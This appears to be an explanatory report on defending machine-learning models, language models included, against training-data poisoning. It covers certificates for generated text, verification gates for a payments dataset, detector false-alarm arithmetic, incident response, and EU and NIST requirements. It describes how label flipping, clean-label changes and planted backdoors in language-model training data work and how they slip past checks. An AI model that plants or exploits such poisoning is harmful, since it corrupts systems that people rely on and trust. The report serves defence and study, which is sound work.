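Each token a language model writes depends on those before it, so changing one token can alter the rest of the answer, and the number of possible answers is enormous. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) presents the first certificates for generated text. It distinguishes *stability*, meaning that no token changes, from *validity*, meaning that the model can't produce a particular harmful output. Many changes of wording are harmless, so validity is often the more useful guarantee.

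Validity is also easier to certify than stability. Suppose 20 models vote on the next token, with eight votes for A, seven for B and five for C, and only C would begin a harmful instruction. Altering one model could make B win, so the choice isn't stable. Making C win outright takes three altered models, because C has to overtake both A and B.

In their largest test, Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 examples of an assistant choosing among 150 software tools into 500 sets of 100, and fine-tuned a separate copy of a one-billion-parameter model on each set. In the median case, changing the assistant's choice to another valid tool call would require altering at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data. The copies chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Changing a wrong choice can also require altering many examples.

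Each answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor because the 500 copies ran one after another, compared with 0.3 seconds for the original model. Running the copies in parallel on enough processors would remove the delay, but not the extra computation. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made answers about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median tolerance fell to 163 examples.

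Certificates for free text are weaker. Ghitu and Wicker trained 20 copies of each of three small models on people's preferences between answers. With run-off voting, the certificates guaranteed that altering any one example would not change roughly the first eight tokens of an answer, on average. With nine altered examples, that guarantee covered only about one token. The validity certificates, which rule out a chosen unsafe answer, held for eight or nine tokens on average against nine altered examples.

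Voting may protect a model better in practice than the proofs can show. When Ghitu and Wicker ran an attack that altered 10% of the preference data, its success rate against one model fell from 48.9% to 5.7% once 20 copies voted. *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (2026) reports that DPA kept targeted errors below 1% with up to 15% of the data poisoned, but that they reached 28% with 40% poisoned. These results depend on the attack, so they don't replace a certificate.

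The language-model certificates cover only the data used for fine-tuning. All 500 copies in the tool test started from the same pretrained model, so a false fact or backdoor in that model could affect every vote. Partitioning the pretraining text as well would avoid this, but each model would have to learn the language from a small fraction of that text.

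## Combining the checks and acting on an alarm

No check described so far catches the 200 relabelled payments in every case. A hash comparison finds them only if someone changed the labels after approval, and the chargeback ledger shows only the 160 that cardholders disputed. The payments firm therefore needs several checks, which it can run at three gates: when data arrives, before training and before release. At each gate, work stops until named people have run the checks and signed the results.

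### Three gates

| Gate | Who runs it | Main checks | Evidence kept | What stops the process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | The team that receives the data, not the supplier or the people who train the model | Supplier's signature, rules, counts, chargeback ledger, independent relabelling of a sample | The delivery as it arrived, its origin and the result of each check | An invalid signature, an unexplained difference in counts, or mismatches that cluster in one group |
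| Before training | An automatic job, and a reviewer who made none of the changes | Recomputed hashes, row-by-row comparison with the last approved version | The signed root, the list of changes, the reviewer's name, the code version and the random seed | Any hash mismatch, or any change without an owner and a reason |
| Before release | Testers who control the verified test set | Required decisions, one-change tests, comparison with a fixed earlier model | The test results, and the model's hash linked to the dataset's root | A failed requirement, or an unexplained cluster of changed decisions |

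For the first gate, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies advise checking a dataset before taking it in, signing it on arrival and not storing suspicious data. The firm should keep suspicious data out of its training store but hold a sealed copy elsewhere, because a rejected delivery is the best evidence of what the supplier sent.

The agencies also suggest that buyers require suppliers to provide a formal certificate that their data is free from known compromise. This is worth asking for, but a supplier who has never looked for altered records can honestly sign it.

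AWS's *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats* gives similar advice for the later gates. It recommends recording who changed the training data, what they changed and when. It also recommends comparing each new model with earlier ones on the same test data and looking for declines in specific areas, which is much more useful than watching overall accuracy. It suggests drift monitoring as an early warning, though drift monitoring wouldn't help detect 200 changed labels in a million.

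The stopping conditions, like the list of required decisions, should be in writing before anyone sees the results. Overriding a gate should require two people and a written reason.

Which gate catches the relabelling depends on who did it. If a contractor supplied the false labels, the first gate should find 160 mismatches with the ledger, all following the same pattern. If an intruder changed the labels after approval, the second gate will find all 200. An insider who can approve changes might get past the second gate, but the third would show 400 changed decisions, all from "block" to "allow".

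### Which checks can reveal which alterations

Comparing the data with an approved version reveals every kind of change made to stored records after approval. The table lists the other checks the firm can use, which matter most when the approved version was already wrong.

| Alteration | Outside evidence | A model's representations | Tests of learned decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| False labels | Yes, if a ledger or second labeller covers the record | Only if most similar records have correct labels | Yes, if the tests cover the affected group |
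| False values or statements | Yes, if the firm has the original source or a reliable reference | Unreliable without a trigger | Yes, if a test depends on the false fact |
| Added records | Yes, if someone else holds a complete list | Sometimes, if the additions form a small separate cluster | Yes, if the tests cover the affected group |
| Deleted records | Yes, with an independent count or list | No | Yes, if the tests cover the affected group |
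| Clean-label changes | Only by comparison with the original file, since the label looks right | Often | Only if the tests include the targeted input |
| Backdoor | Yes, if the altered records also have false labels | Often, if they are neither too few nor half of their class | Only if the tests include the trigger or a search finds it |

A sensitive-data scanner would add almost nothing to this table. A drift monitor could reveal most of these alterations, but only if enough records had changed. If the firm's own code alters records after loading them, checks on the stored data will miss those changes, so the third gate matters most.

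### How many alarms are false

Some of these checks give a definite result for each record, such as whether its hash matches. Others only flag records that look suspicious, and if altered records are rare, most of the flagged ones will be unaltered.

Suppose a detector finds 90% of the 200 altered payments and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,800. It flags 180 altered payments and 9,998 unaltered ones, so only 1.8% of the flagged payments are altered. Investigating all 10,178 at ten minutes each would take about 1,700 hours.

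A second check on the flagged records can shorten the list. It's easiest to work this out with odds, meaning the number of altered records for each unaltered one. If a check flags a share *d* of altered records and a share *f* of unaltered ones, then

odds among flagged records = odds before the check × *d*/*f*.

Before any check, the odds are 200 to 999,800, or about 1 to 5,000. An alarm from the detector multiplies these odds by 0.90/0.01 = 90, which gives about 1 to 56. An alarm from a second check multiplies them by 90 again if that check has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first's.

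| Procedure | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged | Share of flagged records that are altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 180 | 9,998 | 1.8% |
| Two independent checks, both must flag | 162 | 100 | 62% |
| Two independent checks, either may flag | 198 | 19,896 | 1.0% |
| Two checks that share half their false alarms, both must flag | 171 | 4,999 | 3.3% |

With two independent checks, the firm has only 262 records to investigate, which takes about 44 hours, but it misses 38 altered records instead of 20. This tradeoff is worthwhile if the investigators use what they find to search for similar payments.

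In the last row, the checks aren't independent. Each still flags 1% of unaltered records when run alone, but the second also flags half of the first check's false alarms and 95% of the altered records that the first one found. A flag from the second check therefore multiplies the odds that a record was altered by 0.95/0.50 = 1.9 instead of 90. If the two checks always made the same mistakes, the second wouldn't change the odds at all.

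Different checks often make the same mistakes because they rely on the same assumption. According to NIST's taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, methods for cleaning training data rely on poisoned records typically differing from ordinary ones. Several of these methods may therefore flag an unusual but legitimate payment, and all of them may miss a false record that resembles its neighbours.

In the payments case, confident learning and a nearest-neighbour check would both flag the 50 correctly labelled frauds in the narrow pattern. An investigator might mistake the agreement between the two checks for confirmation that the labels are wrong.

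The chargeback ledger makes a better second check because the bank keeps it separately. Suppose it contradicts 80% of the false labels and one in every 1,000 correct labels, because some customers dispute honest purchases. Checking the detector's 10,178 records against the ledger would leave 144 altered records and about ten others. Checking the whole store against the ledger, without the detector, would return 160 altered records and about 1,000 others. That list is already much better than the detector's, so the firm should run the ledger comparison first.

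The firm can test whether two checks are independent by running both on 10,000 records that investigators have verified as correct. If each check wrongly flags 100 records and the checks are independent, the two sets of flagged records should have about one record in common. If they have 50 in common, the checks share an assumption or a source of error, and the firm shouldn't multiply their false-alarm rates.

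### Business tables, fine-tuning sets and web-scale text

The same detector can be useful for one dataset and useless for another. The next table applies its 90% and 1% rates to three invented datasets.

| Dataset | Records | Altered | Flagged | Share of flagged records that are altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning set | 10,000 | 50 | About 145 | 31% |
| Payments table | 1,000,000 | 200 | 10,178 | 1.8% |
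| Web-scale text | 1,000,000,000 | 250 | About 10,000,000 | 0.002% |

For a business table, the most useful checks are hashes, row-by-row comparisons and reconciliation with other organisations' records. The firm can apply all of these to every row, and it can retrain a small model several times to test a suspicion. It has little need for detectors that examine a neural network's representations, and those detectors might not work on payment data.

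A fine-tuning set is usually small enough for a language model to review every example and for people to read everything it flags. The firm can also compare the model before and after fine-tuning. But neither check covers the data used to train the original model. The agencies say developers should provide assurances about their data sources and certify that the training data contained no known compromised data. They advise caution about using a model without such assurances.

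Text collected from the web usually has no approved earlier version or outside ledger to check it against. The agencies recommend relying on consensus, such as trusting a picture's caption only when the same pair appears on many websites. An attacker would then have to alter many sites, but a false claim that many sites have copied would still pass. The agencies advise organisations that lack the resources for proper checks not to use web-crawled data until there is some way to establish trust in it.

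They also suggest adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples if there are only a few. Experiments by Souly and colleagues give reason to doubt that this would work, at least for backdoors in language models, because the number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share of the data.

Nobody could investigate ten million flagged documents, but a developer could discard them. This would remove 1% of the text and leave 25 of the 250 altered documents. In the tests by Souly and colleagues, even 100 were too few to plant the backdoor. The main danger is that a detector may flag all kinds of unusual text, so the developer should check that discarding the flagged documents doesn't remove most of the text in a rare language or a new field of research.

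The payments firm, by contrast, has to correct its false labels rather than delete them. Correcting the 180 that the detector found would raise the narrow pattern's score to 57.5%, enough to block it again, whereas deleting them would raise it only to about 23%.

### Responding to an alarm

Suppose the third gate fails because the new model allows payments that fit the narrow pattern. If the firm has not released the model, customers are safe for the moment. If an earlier altered model is already in use, the firm should immediately switch back to a model that passes the test the new one failed, or send payments that fit the pattern to human reviewers. It can then work through the problem step by step.

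1. *Freeze the data and logs.* The firm stops training jobs and edits to the store, turns off automatic log deletion and copies everything to an account that the data team doesn't control. It replaces any key that an intruder may have used.
2. *Establish when the change entered.* The firm looks for the first signed version that contains any of the false labels. With 365 daily versions, it can start in the middle and halve the range each time, so nine comparisons are enough, provided that nobody changed the labels back in between. If the first version already contains false labels, they probably came from the supplier.
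3. *List the models trained since.* The list should include models built on those models or trained on their outputs. The firm should also look for test sets and blocking thresholds that it derived from the altered records.
4. *Restore the last verified version.* This means the last version from before the change whose hashes match its signed manifest, which may be older than the latest backup.
5. *Correct the records.* Restoring an old version also removes every payment and genuine correction added since. The firm reapplies these after checking them, and settles disputed labels from outside evidence.
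6. *Retrain* every affected model that is still in use, from the corrected and newly signed data.
7. *Repeat the test that raised the alarm*, then run the rest of the third gate. If the same test fails again, the firm has missed some of the altered records or misidentified the cause.

If the labels were false from the first delivery, the firm has no earlier version to restore, so it has to correct the records in place. It should also check the supplier's other deliveries.

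NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft, recommends a shorter version of this. Its suggested steps include reducing the model's access to data, tools and networks, finding the problem through logs, and restoring stable backups of the model and "potentially even previous dataset versions". In a poisoning case, restoring the dataset shouldn't be optional, because a firm that restored only the model would reintroduce the problem when it next retrained on the altered ​store.

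The firm should practise this procedure before it needs it, using a copy of the data with some labels deliberately changed. The rehearsal would show whether the old versions can be restored and whether the list of models is complete. It would also measure how many of the altered records each check finds.

### Telling an error from an attack

The number and direction of the wrong labels can rule out some explanations. If 1% of all labels were wrong at random, the narrow pattern would contain about four errors, and some of them would probably be legitimate payments marked as fraud. Chance can't explain two hundred errors that all mark fraud as legitimate.

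The 200 labels could still be an honest mistake. A programmer might have written a rule that automatically closes disputes for a certain combination of payment details, so every affected fraud is stored as legitimate. An attack would produce the same labels, so the firm has to look outside the dataset to tell the two apart.

A fault in the code usually leaves a trace in the software's change history, and rerunning the old code on the original records should reproduce the errors exactly. An attack is more likely if someone used a stolen key, gave a false reason for the edits, deleted log entries or profited from the payments. Even then, someone other than the account's owner may have used the account named in the access log.

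Sometimes the firm will never know whether a change was deliberate, because a labeller who misunderstood the instructions and one who took a bribe may submit identical work. NIST's practice guide on data integrity lists malicious insiders and honest mistakes together among the causes of damage.

The seven steps for repairing the data and models are the same whether the change was an attack or a mistake, because a model trained on false labels is wrong either way. The firm should assume an attack during the first step, because deleted logs may be impossible to recover, while treating a mistake as an attack wastes only a few hours of work.

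The firm's next steps depend on whether the change was a mistake or an attack. After a mistake, the firm fixes the code or the instructions and tests the fix. After an attack, it has to remove the attacker's access, preserve evidence for the police and review everything else the same account changed. It should also check its logs and test sets against copies held elsewhere, since the attacker may have altered those too.

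### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act explicitly requires measures against data poisoning, but only for "high-risk" systems. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires these systems to have, where appropriate, measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks on the training data or on pre-trained components used in training.

As of December 2026, this duty does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the new dates.

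| Type of high-risk system | Article 15 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

According to the National Law Review, Annex III includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, with an earlier deadline of 2 August 2026 for these uses. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are covered only if their design changes significantly later. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

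The payments firm's model is probably outside Article 15, because Annex III's entry on credit scoring makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. That exception would not cover a bank that used the same data to decide who gets a loan.

Article 15 doesn't specify a test or how many altered records a system must withstand. It requires technical measures "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". The 2026 regulation lists delays in preparing technical standards as one reason for changing the timetable. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. One difficulty is that the general duty in the same paragraph of Article 15 concerns attempts by "unauthorised third parties". An employee with permission to edit the records doesn't clearly fit that description,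 although the sentence about data poisoning has no such limit.

Developers must also state their system's accuracy in its instructions for use. This requirement gives little protection against a targeted attack, because the altered payments model could match an honestly declared overall accuracy almost exactly.

Nolte and colleagues also discuss Article 55, which sets cybersecurity duties for the most powerful general-purpose models. According to the Commission's timeline, the rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later.

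### What NIST advises

NIST's advice is voluntary for most private firms but more specific than Article 15. Its *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) tells developers to analyse data for signs of poisoning and tampering before using it to train, test or fine-tune a model, and to verify the data's integrity and, where known, its provenance. It suggests methods such as anomaly detection, fact-checking and human examination. NIST accepts that developers cannot trace every record's origin, and asks them to document which data has no known source.

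The document gives high priority to the analysis, medium priority to tracking provenance, and low priority to archiving the files and supporting data for each software release. A firm worried about poisoning should rank archiving higher, because it can restore a verified version only if it kept one.

Two newer NIST projects are unfinished. In December 2025, NIST released a draft profile that covers incident response, and its *Cyber SI Profile* page shows that it is still reviewing comments on the draft. The other project adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls to AI. In its January 2026 outline, NIST (2026) proposes controls for integrity, provenance, logging and system changes, and expects organisations not to deploy a model that fails their quality measures. This expectation is close to the third gate, although each organisation has to choose its own measures.

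NIST planned to publish the first full drafts of these controls by the end of June 2026. In October, its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* page still had only the January outline. Both projects now have "Super Intelligence" in their names because an executive order of September 29, 2026 told federal agencies to use that term instead of "Artificial Intelligence". According to its outline, NIST will finish the whole series in 2027 if it has the resources.
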